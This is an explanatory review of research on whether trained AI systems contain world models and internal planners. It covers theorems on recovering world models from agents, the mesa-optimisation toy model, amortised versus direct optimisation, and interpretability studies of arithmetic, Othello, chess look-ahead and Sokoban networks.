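P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible policy succeeds)

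where δ is the allowed failure rate. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who knows the policy can then work out the probability *P* that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose the true probability is 50% and the agent's failure rate δ is 0.1. The estimate is within 7.5 percentage points at depth 101 and within 0.75 points at depth 10,001. Even if δ is 0.9, the estimate is within about 7 points if the agent maintains that rate up to depth 1,001. For rare events, though, the error can be large compared with the probability.

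The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a lever opens a door with some unknown probability, and the agent has to pull it ten times. Its first action commits it to betting either that the door will open at most *r* times or that it will open more than *r* times. A good agent chooses "more" if *r* is 0 and "at most" if *r* is 10, so it switches somewhere in between.

If the door opens 30% of the time, the chance that it opens at most twice in ten pulls is 38%, and at most three times, 65%. An optimal agent therefore switches when *r* reaches 3. Someone who sees only this switch can conclude, without examining the agent's internals, that the probability is between about 26% and 36%. With a hundred pulls, a switch at 30 narrows the range to between 29.6% and 30.6%. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, so its bets narrow the range less.

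This method doesn't work for agents that pursue only immediate goals, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method would either. To choose the better of two levers, an agent needs to know only which is more likely to open the door. If it prefers the left lever, that lever might work 99% of the time or 2% of the time. So competence at one-step tasks, however many, is no evidence of an accurate world model.

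Richens and colleagues also tested their method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained it on longer and longer records of random movement, which made it better at deep goals. The average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as the theorem suggests. But the agent violated the theorem's condition, because it failed completely on some goals at every depth and with every amount of training. The method still worked because the agent did well on average.

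### Weaker assumptions

This matters because no realistic agent could meet the original condition for goals of unlimited depth. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent isn't optimal and chooses its action from the current state and goal alone, then for any failure rate below 1, some goal is deep enough to make the agent fail more often than that. If steps are independent, for example, the shortfall compounds, so an agent whose chance of success at each step is 99% of the best possible would complete a thousand steps only 0.004% as often as the best agent.

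Lu and colleagues therefore look at one transition at a time. An agent that completes purchases on websites may need to know exactly what the checkout button does and almost nothing about the rest of the page. They test the agent on goals whose difficulty depends only on the chosen transition. For a transition probability of 50%, a failure rate of 0.1 and a goal depth of 100, their bound on the error is 3.7 percentage points. Deeper goals can't bring it below about 3.1 points unless the failure rate also falls. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can only check an agent's knowledge of transitions that the tester already knows.

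*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement to do well on every goal with a limit on average losses. Its results also cover agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state. As in the earlier proof, the agent has to bet on what will happen. If an event has a 90% chance and the agent bets against it one time in ten, its success rate is about 9% below the best possible. If the chance is 51%, betting the wrong way every time lowers the rate by only about 4%. An agent with low average losses must therefore get most of the clear cases right, but can be wrong about the close ones.

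Nayebi uses this to derive a result about memory. Suppose two rooms look identical, but pressing a button opens the door in one and locks it in the other. An agent that remembers nothing about how it got there has to bet the same way in both rooms, so it will lose in one of them. The agent can therefore keep its losses low only if its memory distinguishes the rooms. The same applies to two sets of rules that look alike on screen but call for opposite bets, so the player of a thousand games would need to keep track of which rules it was playing under, at least where the difference affected its choices.

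This is probably the result closest to Ruthenis's claim, since it proves that varied rules can require a system to contain information about those rules. A manager with a thousand specialists meets this requirement if it remembers which specialist is playing. Nayebi also stresses that the required structure depends on the tests, and that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Even perfect bets don't reveal an event's exact probability, because the right bet is the same at 60% as at 90%. To recover the probability, Nayebi has to offer the agent a choice between the event and lotteries with various known chances.

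Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the original theorem more directly. The policy may now be partly random, as long as its failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin to choose between the two bets every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that it is enough to test simpler goals that offer just two sequences, such as the door opening *r* times in a row or staying closed *s* times in a row.

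In his extension to agents that can't see the full state, a good agent must still know the chance of moving from one state to another, even if every state looks the same to it. This is because the goals refer to the real states, and an agent can achieve such a goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing these probabilities.

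### From a world model to a planner

These theorems take a goal as given, whereas Ruthenis needs to infer one. As Richens and colleagues explain, planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what an agent wants, derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their theorem derives a world model from a policy and a goal. It can't show that the system has a goal of its own, because the experimenter supplies a new one for each test. The program that takes its goal from whichever game is on the screen would satisfy the theorem.

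Richens and colleagues keep the effects of actions fixed and change only the goals, while Ruthenis's games change both. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) shows that agents that adapt to changes in the environment must have learned a *causal* model, one that includes which features of the world affect which others. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments therefore requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. This supports the part of Ruthenis's argument about flexible models, but it is still a result about knowledge.

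An observer can also recover a world model from the behaviour of a system that never uses one. Suppose the lever player is a lookup table with one row for each value of *r* from 0 to 10. The rows for 0, 1 and 2 contain "more", and the rest contain "at most". An observer can work out from the whole table that the door opens about 30% of the time. But no row contains that number, and the lever player uses only one row to answer each question. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

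The size argument helps a little. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no system of realistic size could store a separate response to each. It would have to generate its responses from something more compact, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. Yet a player could store the number 30%, multiply it by the number of pulls, and choose "at most" whenever *r* is at least the result. For ten pulls, this gives the same answers as the table. This player uses a tiny model of the lever, but it applies a formula and never searches through possible plans.

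Cifuentes observes that the goals in his proof have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the lever as many times as it needs to. One optimal policy makes a single calculated choice at the start and then moves at random. Passing these tests therefore requires arithmetic but no ability to find a route. A penalty for taking too long would make routes matter, but Cifuentes warns that it might also make his theorem false.

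A planner is easy to imagine in a larger world, where the agent has to combine many transitions and no simple formula gives the answer. To prove that planning is necessary there, someone would have to show that every alternative takes too much memory, computation or training. The world-model theorems put no limit on any of these. Such limits matter because they can make a planner fail too. In Flint's example, a very general program for modelling the world and searching through plans would do almost nothing of interest when connected to sensors and motors, because it would be far too slow.

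## When training favours search over stored heuristics

A planner that needed an hour for every button press would lose most of the thousand games. Training will favour planning only if looking ahead wins more points than the extra time loses. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger and colleagues, describes this trade-off with a toy model. The paper assumes that training has a limited amount of effort to divide between tuning stored responses and building an internal search procedure, and works out the best split.

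*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this part of the paper, measures effort in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidates, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. A reader asked how many times gradient descent halves the set, and commenters settled on measuring the result of training. If only one in 1,024 possible settings of a network does as well as the trained one, training has supplied ten bits.

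Let *P* be the total number of bits that training can spend and *N* the number of tasks. Each task needs a completely different policy. A search procedure that supplies *x* bits of selection in every task costs training *f*(*x*) bits to build. Training has to divide whatever is left among the *N* tasks, but the finished system can use its whole search procedure on whichever task it faces. The selection that each task receives is therefore:

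(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Hubinger and colleagues assume that training picks the *x* that makes this total largest, without using more than *P*. One more bit of search adds a full bit to every task. Getting the same result by tuning would take *N* bits, one for each task. Adding search therefore increases the total as long as the next bit of search requires less than *N*.

For example, let *P* be 100 and *f*(*x*) be *x*². The next bit of search then uses about 2*x* of *P*, so the best amount of search is *N*/2, up to a limit of *x* = 10, where search uses all of *P*.

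| Tasks (*N*) | Search (*x*) | Cost of building it | Tuning per task | Total per task | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 99.75 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 24 | 26 | 25 |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0.1 |

With a single task, search makes almost no difference. With 20 or more, the whole budget goes into search. With a thousand, spending the budget on tuning instead would give each task only a tenth of a bit. Hubinger and colleagues see a similar contrast in nature. Evolution had to spread its tuning of plants across a very wide range of conditions, so plants have simple responses. Animals with nervous systems can do some of the selecting themselves.

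The choice of *x*² means that a small amount of search requires very few bits, which may be unrealistic, because predicting the next screen doesn't help a program that can't rank the results. If any search at all requires a fixed 30 bits in addition to *x*², it isn't worth building for ten tasks or fewer. At eleven tasks, the best amount of search jumps from zero to 5.5 bits.

Gradient descent may be unable to make that jump. It changes a network in small steps and follows the ones that improve the score, so it may never complete a planner if a half-built one doesn't improve the score. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem *reachability*. Training can reach an optimiser only if performance rises more or less steadily along some route to it. Ruthenis proposes such a route in the story about the platform game, where even a crude model helps with spikes and vases.

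### Tasks that overlap

The result depends heavily on the assumption that each task needs a completely different policy. Suppose instead that a fraction *s* of what training learns about one task helps equally in all the others. The total for each task becomes:

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*) + *x*

If the games share half of what they need, the best amount of search for 20 games falls from 10 bits to 0.95, and it never exceeds 1 bit however many games are added. A thousand games that overlap this much have the same effect in the formula as two entirely separate ones. If the games share a tenth, search can take up at most a quarter of the budget. Search can take up the whole budget only if the games share less than a twentieth and there are enough of them.

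A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* made this objection using GPT-2, a language model from 2019. GPT-2 did well on many different tasks by applying the same policy to all of them, predicting the next piece of text. The commenter suspected that this was why the success of general pre-training seemed to contradict the toy model. The difficulty for Ruthenis is that the tricks the specialists share, such as recognising walls, reduce the pressure towards search before a planner exists.

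The amount of training needed to build search might also depend on the number of tasks. Hubinger and colleagues assume that it mostly doesn't, because a search algorithm looks the same whatever the task. Another reader thought this was clearly false for any realistic optimiser, which needs knowledge of its tasks to search efficiently. For example, finding the longest route through a network is very hard in general, but easy if all the links are one-way and there are no loops. One co-author accepted that the amount of training would vary, but expected tasks to differ mainly in how much search they need.

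If the training effort needed to produce the planner grew in proportion to *N*, the factors of *N* would cancel, leaving *P*/*N* − *g*(*x*) + *x*, where *g*(*x*) is the training effort per task. Adding tasks would then no longer make more search worthwhile. This could happen if training had to teach the planner the rules of every game separately. A planner that works out the rules during play avoids most of that effort. The toy model therefore supports Ruthenis best if the system can already learn new rules quickly, which is a large part of what he wants to explain.

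### Short programs and fast ones

Training might favour search even with only one environment, if it selects for policies with short descriptions. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that must output a path through a single long maze. A list of the turns gets longer as the maze does, but a program for finding paths stays the same length. A training process that selected for the shortest policy could therefore arrive at the program, which would solve every other maze too.

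The shortest program can also be very slow. Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) gives the example of bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. Bogosort is only a few lines long, but it needs an average of 3.6 million shuffles to sort ten playing cards.

Vendrov thinks people overestimate how often training will produce search because they imagine training works like a human programmer. Programmers like short programs, since their own time usually costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent starts with a network that does a fixed amount of calculation on each input, perhaps 50 successive steps of 100 million multiplications and additions each. It then adjusts the network's parameters to get the best results from that calculation. If the network uses some of the calculation to compare possible moves, less is left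 for recognising the situation and responding well.

Hubinger and colleagues had accepted part of this. They expected pressure towards short descriptions to favour mesa-optimisers and pressure towards short running times to work against them. They also conjectured that the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimiser.

Vendrov makes an exception for environments with few regularities to exploit, such as mazes that change at random. A network can't learn shortcuts there, so it loses little by searching. He also treats humans as a special case, because evolution selects DNA, which has to describe the whole brain in a much more compact form, and this favours short general procedures. Gradient descent instead adjusts every connection in a network directly. Ruthenis uses the fact that evolution produced planners as an informal check on his argument, but this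 difference makes it weaker evidence about neural networks than it looks.

Wentworth disagreed with Vendrov about what counts as search. For Vendrov, the more candidates a process evaluates before choosing one, the more it resembles search. By this standard, people hardly search at all, because they might consider a few dozen possibilities where a computer would evaluate millions. Wentworth calls evaluating candidates this way "brute force search". He uses "search" for any general method that takes a problem and returns a plan that solves it, and he thinks skilled people do this mostly by finding subproblems and analogies.

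A person who imagines twelve routes to the airport, predicts how long each will take and picks the fastest is doing internal search as defined here. Vendrov's point about how much computation search takes is a good reason to doubt that a network would compare a million moves in one pass, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would use heuristics to narrow the options to a dozen and then compare those. Another commenter expected networks to end up with this sort of mixture of heuristics and search.

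### What it takes to predict

Chess programs provide some evidence about how far a system can get without search. DeepMind's AlphaZero combines a trained network with a hand-written tree search. A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* expected the network to play very well without the tree search and to keep improving as it got larger. One of the paper's authors put the network alone at about International Master level, which is excellent for a human but far below the complete program. The author also suspected that the network was doing some search of its own.

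The reader went further and claimed that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. Another commenter answered with an invented game. The player starts with a random string and each turn adds A or B to the end. A fixed formula then scrambles the result into a code called a *hash*, which becomes the new string. After ten turns, the player wins if the first bit of the hash is 1.

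Someone who guesses will win about half the time. Practice is unlikely to help much, because hashes are designed to give similar strings completely different codes. But a player that can compute the hash can test strings of letters before making a move, and will find a winning one after two attempts on average. The first reader replied that the claim was only about realistic tasks, but couldn't say what made a task realistic.

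Search succeeds in this game because the player has a perfect model. With a slightly wrong formula, search would do no better than guessing. The reader who defended heuristics made a similar point about AlphaZero, whose programmers gave it the exact rules of chess. For the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft, developers relied mostly on training and didn't use AlphaZero's method. The reader doubted that a mesa-optimiser would know its options, their consequences and the value of those consequences well enough to search successfully in new situations.

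Prediction gets harder as plans get longer. If each predicted step has a 5% chance of being wrong, a plan of 14 steps is more likely than not to contain a mistake. Beren Millidge, in a comment under *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortized Optimization* (2022), wrote that alignment researchers tend to underestimate this problem compared with people who build planning systems. In practice, engineers have the system take one step, observe what happened, and plan again. This reduces the damage from bad predictions, but planning at every step takes more computation.

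### Leaving the consequences to training

DragonGod's 2023 LessWrong post *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* uses these costs to make a general argument about where planning takes place. It starts by distinguishing processes that select systems, such as evolution or gradient descent, from the systems they select.

One of DragonGod's examples is a child who avoids stubbing her toes because it hurts. If she were planning to have as many descendants as possible, she would have to predict how a stubbed toe might affect her chances of having children decades later. Natural selection produced her aversion without any such prediction, because people who felt pain and avoided injuries left more descendants. Similarly, a game-playing program can be trained on whether it actually wins, while a planner has to estimate the consequences of its moves before making them.

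Training also has far more time and computing power than the trained system has when it acts. A robot may have a fraction of a second to choose a movement, but its training can last for months. Companies need their finished models to be cheap to run, so they often spend extra on training to make a smaller model good enough. Beyond a certain point, no amount of computing power will help a planner, because tiny errors grow until its predictions are useless.

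DragonGod distinguishes between *partial* and *total* optimisation. A partial optimiser uses search for particular jobs, such as planning a trip or choosing a chess move. A total optimiser chooses everything it does for its expected effect on a fixed final goal. If its goal were to save the most lives, it would eat and sleep only because that was the best way to save lives. DragonGod thinks that evolution and gradient descent can be total optimisers but that the systems they produce can't be, except in very simple worlds such as board games. If so, most of what looks like planning by these systems would come from the process that selected them.

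A commenter replied that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, expect a system to eventually replace its heuristics with the ability to optimise as it goes. After a discussion with DragonGod, the commenter agreed that explicit thought is too slow for most decisions, but still thought it would work best in unfamiliar situations and stressed its importance for revising the heuristics.

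Another commenter questioned how much evolution accomplishes. If half of all children die before they can reproduce, their deaths supply at most one bit of selection per generation. Even a generous estimate, including competition among sperm, came to 75 bits. A programmer might write a thousand lines of code in a day, each containing more than 75 bits. Somebody else objected that the two kinds of bits aren't comparable, because evolution tests a complete organism in a real environment, while a day of programming doesn't supply 75 bits of information about which kinds of brain produce intelligence.

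DragonGod's argument mainly challenges Ruthenis's claim that the planner takes over and overrides the heuristics. It poses much less of a challenge to the claim that the system contains a planner, because a partial optimiser contains one too. Training can also spare the program from having to predict consequences, but only in the kinds of situation that training includes. When the program meets game 1,001, where red tiles are the prize, nothing in its past has tested what happens when it touches one, so it has to find out during play or predict the answer.

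### Paying once or paying every time

Millidge's post describes the same trade-off in terms of when a system pays for its answers. *Direct optimisation* works out an answer from scratch each time. *Amortised optimisation* learns in advance how to get from a situation to a good answer, and afterwards just applies what it has learned. The word comes from accounting, where a business spreads a large cost over many years. In symbols, for a situation *x* and a set of possible answers *A*:

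direct: answer = the *y* in *A* with the lowest predicted loss in situation *x*

amortised: answer = *F*(*x*), where training has already fitted *F* to many examples of situations and good answers

Suppose direct optimisation uses 1,000 units of computing for each decision, while amortised optimisation uses a million units in training and then one unit for each decision. After about a thousand decisions, amortised optimisation has used less computing in total. After a million decisions, it has used 2 million units, compared with a billion for direct optimisation. But if every decision were so unusual that the learned function was no help, the million units used in training would be wasted.

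A commenter gave an example from language models. Developers often train a *reward model*, a separate network that scores answers. They can have the language model write, say, a hundred answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score. This is direct optimisation, and it takes about a hundred times as much computation per question as writing one answer. Alternatively, they can use the scores to train the language model to write a high-scoring answer at the first attempt.

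Almost all of machine learning was amortised when Millidge wrote the post. The strongest game-playing programs combined amortisation with search. AlphaGo's search, for example, starts from moves that a trained network suggests, and uses another learned estimate to judge positions without playing them out to the end. People also seem to mix planning with habit. Millidge expected human-level AI to be a mixture that is mostly amortised, because amortisation saves so much computation, though he was very uncertain about this.

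He also expected the two kinds of system to fail differently. A direct optimiser with more computing power can find plans unlike anything it has done before. An amortised optimiser is limited by how well its learned function works outside its training examples, so its behaviour should stay closer to what developers have already seen. A commenter pointed out that this behaviour isn't automatically safer, because the training examples could include bad behaviour.

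In Millidge's terms, Ruthenis claims that amortised training will end up building a direct optimiser inside the network. (AlphaZero's tree search is a direct optimiser but not a mesa-optimiser, because programmers wrote it by hand. A reader of DragonGod's summary of Millidge's post, *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, thought the two terms sounded like names for the same thing.) Millidge thought it would be difficult for the networks of 2022 to learn a direct optimiser, because they passed information through a fixed number of layers, with no loops and no way to follow separate branches of a plan. Some readers thought he was too confident, since nobody knew what kinds of search a large network could fit into its layers.

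Millidge pointed out that a language model can get around the limit by storing intermediate results in its output, which it reads as it writes. Hubinger and colleagues had also expected this kind of memory to favour mesa-optimisers, because it gives a system more time to finish its calculations. Developers now routinely train language models to write long chains of reasoning before answering, so the fixed number of layers is a much weaker obstacle than it was when Millidge wrote.

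According to *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive*, another LessWrong post, people who overlook the work done in training may assume a system can't be very refined because it calculates so little when it acts. A commenter there guessed that selection starts to produce predictors when the environment is too complicated and varies too much from place to place for fixed responses to work.

### Experiments with more tasks

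Researchers can test part of this guess by training similar networks on different numbers of tasks, as Louis Kirsch and colleagues did in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022). A transformer is the type of network behind current language models. The researchers made many tasks from one set of images by scrambling the images and reassigning the labels. In each task, the network was given a series of labelled images and had to label the next one. Its connections stayed fixed during the series, so it had to learn the meaning of the labels from the examples, which is called *in-context learning*.

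Kirsch and colleagues found transitions between three kinds of behaviour as they increased the number of tasks or the size of the network. A network could memorise its training data, identify which training task it was facing and respond accordingly (much like Ruthenis's manager with a thousand specialists), or work out a new task from the examples alone.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Allan Raventós and colleagues found a similar change. Each task was a hidden rule that multiplied the input numbers by fixed weights and added up the results, with a little random noise. The network had to predict the next output from examples of inputs and outputs. The researchers chose this problem because they could calculate the best possible predictions and compare the network's with them.

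Someone who knows the full list of training rules can predict best by working out which of them fit the examples, while someone who expects any rule at all can predict best with ridge regression, a standard statistical formula. Networks trained on few rules behaved as if they were using the list, and did badly on new rules. Once the number of training rules passed a threshold in the low tens of thousands, the networks' predictions closely matched ridge regression, and they could handle new rules too. This happened even though using the list would still have given slightly better predictions on the training rules.

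This is good evidence for one part of Ruthenis's argument, that with enough variety a network can stop relying on separate solutions and learn a general method. The change can be fairly sudden. But the general method here is equivalent to a formula, which the network can apply without comparing possible actions or pursuing a goal in the world. The tasks also share a lot of structure, since every rule multiplies and adds in the same way, and this makes a compact general method possible.

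DeepMind ran much larger experiments with games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a collection of simulated three-dimensional worlds in which players move around and handle objects. DeepMind trained agents on hundreds of thousands of different games, then tested them on new ones, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The agents did reasonably well at many of these without further training. Sometimes they seemed to experiment, moving objects around until the arrangement matched the goal.

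In XLand, each agent's input included a description of its goal. The goals, the layout and the other players changed from game to game, but the movements and physics stayed the same. XLand is therefore stronger evidence that an agent can pursue whatever goal it is given than that it can learn new rules. It is also close to the case Ruthenis's critics described, in which a program takes its goal from each game and has none of its own.

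DeepMind's next version came closer to Ruthenis's thousand games. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), the researchers added rules that turned objects into other objects when they touched, and could hide those rules from the agent. The agent, AdA, had several attempts at each task and kept its memory between them. In new tasks it tried combining objects, remembered the results, and used them in later attempts. It improved about as quickly as human players did, although its connection weights no longer changed.

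A system that adapts like this is close to being an optimiser by Ruthenis's loose definition, but it could adapt without internal search. An agent might learn to try every untested pair of objects, avoid any pair that ruined an earlier attempt, and repeat whatever worked. These heuristics for exploring would be useful under very many rules. The network that Wang and colleagues trained on the two-step task also adapted with fixed connections, and it too may have done so without internal search.

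A planner would have an advantage in tasks that require combining several rules it learned separately. Suppose an agent discovers in one attempt that a cube and a ball make a pyramid, and in another that a pyramid and a key make the prize. If it only repeats successful sequences, it has never seen the full sequence from cube and ball to prize. If it uses the two rules to work backwards from the prize, it could get the prize on the next attempt, though a stored rule such as "collect the missing ingredient" might be enough for a chain this short. Longer chains with several competing routes would be a harder test.

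Researchers who train language models across many environments must now decide how to count tasks, as in the toy model. The warning about surface variety in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* applies here too. If a thousand environments all rewarded the same few habits, such as reading the instructions twice and checking the output, training on them would put little pressure on a model to learn anything more general.

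## What has been found inside trained networks

DeepMind's AdA tried out combinations of objects in games it had never seen, and either planning or good exploration habits could explain its scores. The most direct way to tell which is to trace the calculations inside a network, but researchers can only partly do this. Most of their detailed results cover small networks that play one game, or a single narrow skill of a larger network.

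Inside a network, a plan would have to be a pattern in the *activations*, the numbers that its units produce while processing an input. Researchers look for such patterns with a *probe*, a simple statistical model trained to read one fact from the activations, such as which way a box will move next. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. So researchers also edit the activations and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

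*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes having a plan from searching for one. A plan is a sequence of future actions, and a network causally represents it if a simple probe can read the plan and editing it changes the network's later actions. Search, which the paper defines much like internal search, also requires comparing several plans. A network could have a plan without search if a stored rule, such as "when the corridor is blocked, go round by the left", supplied the whole route at once. To support Ruthenis's claim about machinery for pursuing goals, researchers would need evidence that the network compares plans, which is the hardest kind to find.

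### Sums without a method

Arithmetic looks like an ideal case for compression, because a short set of instructions can add any two numbers, while a table of every answer would be infinitely long. Ruthenis used an arithmetic example, the formula *n* + *n* = 2*n*, to defend his argument.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used *activation patching*, in which they ran a model on one sum and replaced the activations of a single component with those from a different sum, such as "21 + 17 =". If the answer shifted, the component mattered. In Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely, the components identified this way accounted for 96% of its performance on the sums. In the later layers, which produce the answer, about 200 units per layer (1.5%) were enough.

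Most of these units respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls within certain limits. Such rules could combine to single out an answer. If one favours numbers from 150 to 180 and another favours answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy both. A third rule could then pick out 158, even though none of the three performs the subtraction.

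Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important units to patterns of this kind. When they disabled all the units for one pattern, accuracy on the sums that fitted it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, while accuracy on other sums fell less. They also followed another model, Pythia-6.9B, through most of its training. The heuristics built up gradually, and disabling 25 relevant units per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage they checked. So they found no point at which the model switched between stored rules and a general method.

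The models may have had little chance to learn the school method. Llama3-8B receives every whole number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, so its input doesn't contain the separate digits that a child would subtract column by column. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently, and that they chose the categories of heuristic themselves. Still, the result shows that training can fail to produce a compact procedure even when one exists and would be useful across a huge number of cases.

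Othello-GPT is a network that received the moves of random Othello games and learned to predict which moves were legal next. Its input never included the board, but a probe can read from its activations whether each square is empty and, if not, whose disc is on it. If researchers edit the activations to change a square, the network's predictions fit the edited board. Othello-GPT therefore has something like a world model.

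Researchers who analysed the network in 2024 found that it seemed to work out the board with many small rules. One of them amounts to "if somebody has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". This rule works only in that part of the board and is sometimes wrong, in which case later layers correct the mistake. Other units detect the arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. The game has 1,036 such arrangements, and single units in three of the layers detected about three-quarters of them almost perfectly. Disabling these units lowered the probability of the matching move by only about 1.5 percentage points on average, which suggests that each has a small effect. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contained a compact algorithm.

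A person following an Othello game updates the board after each move. A transformer can't easily do this, because its early layers can't use the board that its last layers worked out for the previous move. It has to rebuild the position from the list of moves each time. The bag of rules may therefore reflect the network's design more than a general tendency of training to produce heuristics. Othello-GPT's training also gave it no incentive to plan, since it learned from random moves and got no reward for winning.

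### Grandmaster chess in one pass

Planning does help in chess. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how well a network could play chess without programmed search in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took ten million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates. During play, the network rates each legal move and a short program picks the highest-rated one.

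It reached a rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. The ratings below come from a tournament among the programs, and solving a puzzle requires finding the whole winning sequence of moves.

| Player | Programmed tree search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter transformer | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
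| AlphaZero, move-choosing network | no | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, full program | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move-choosing network | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, full program | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The transformer had seen only 1.33% of the puzzle positions in training, so memorising positions can't explain its score. In Millidge's terms, it amortised Stockfish's earlier search, which would have taken a single computer about 8,864 days.

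Unlike a planner, the network can also fail to finish a won game. When several moves all lead to a certain win, it rates them equally and may keep switching from one winning line to another. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose among the moves in such positions.

The study is often useful to people who argue that heuristics can achieve a great deal, but it measures how well the network plays and doesn't show how it chooses moves. "Without search" means that nobody programmed a search, though the layers could still contain one. When Ruoss and colleagues compared smaller networks that all had the same number of parameters, those with 8 or 16 layers solved about 80% of puzzles and those with 2 or 4 layers solved about half. More layers allow more consecutive steps of calculation, which search needs, but many other processes need them too.

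### The square where the rook will land

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked inside a network of about the same strength. They used the move-choosing part of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that works much like AlphaZero, without its tree search. This network takes a position and gives a probability for every legal move.

Simple rules are enough for most chess positions, so Jenner and colleagues collected hard ones. From 900,000 puzzles they kept the 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one of these, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a pawn has to take it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate from h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third.

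If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6. The researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that spoiled the winning move but hardly affected the weaker network's choice. They then copied the activations for a single square from the altered board into the network's calculation for the original. Doing this to the third move's square in the tenth of the network's 15 layers had an average effect equivalent to cutting the winning move's probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the squares with no obvious role in each puzzle was, on average, equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%.

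They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first's. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type in the network, was enough in more than a tenth of the puzzles to turn a 50% probability into 18% or less. Other components follow the way a particular piece moves, so a "rook" component links squares a rook could travel between. Blocking the information that the matching components carried from the third move's square had an effect at least as large in 60% of the puzzles tested. So the network seems to use information about what a rook on h4 would attack even when no rook is there yet. A probe could identify the third move's square 92% of the time, compared with 15% in an untrained network.

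A heuristic explanation could be that the network has stored thousands of tactical patterns, and h4 matters because it is part of one. That would explain the square's effect, but it explains the piece components less well, unless the patterns include instructions for following a piece from an imagined square, which would already be a kind of look-ahead.

The harder problem is that Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares lines. Their selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the puzzles they kept, against 47% in the original collection, and the effects were weaker in the other puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and reported that the network can use information about positions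 up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence. How much it does so varies greatly with the position.

A network can also look ahead and still play a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies Jenner's tests to "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether look-ahead failed on them or worked normally but was overridden. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. In Ruthenis's story, the planner gains influence until it overrides the heuristics, but here learned priors can still prevail in a network that already has some ability to look ahead.

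### Routes through a warehouse

The best evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards alone, without being given a model of the game. The network is recurrent and does three rounds of computation before every step, so it can keep working on the same problem.

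The researchers guessed that a planner would store, for each square of the maze, the direction in which a box will next leave it. Probes could read this direction, and also the direction from which the player would next enter the square. When drawn as arrows on the maze, the readings formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once during the first few steps, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, a route ran into an obstacle and a longer one replaced it.

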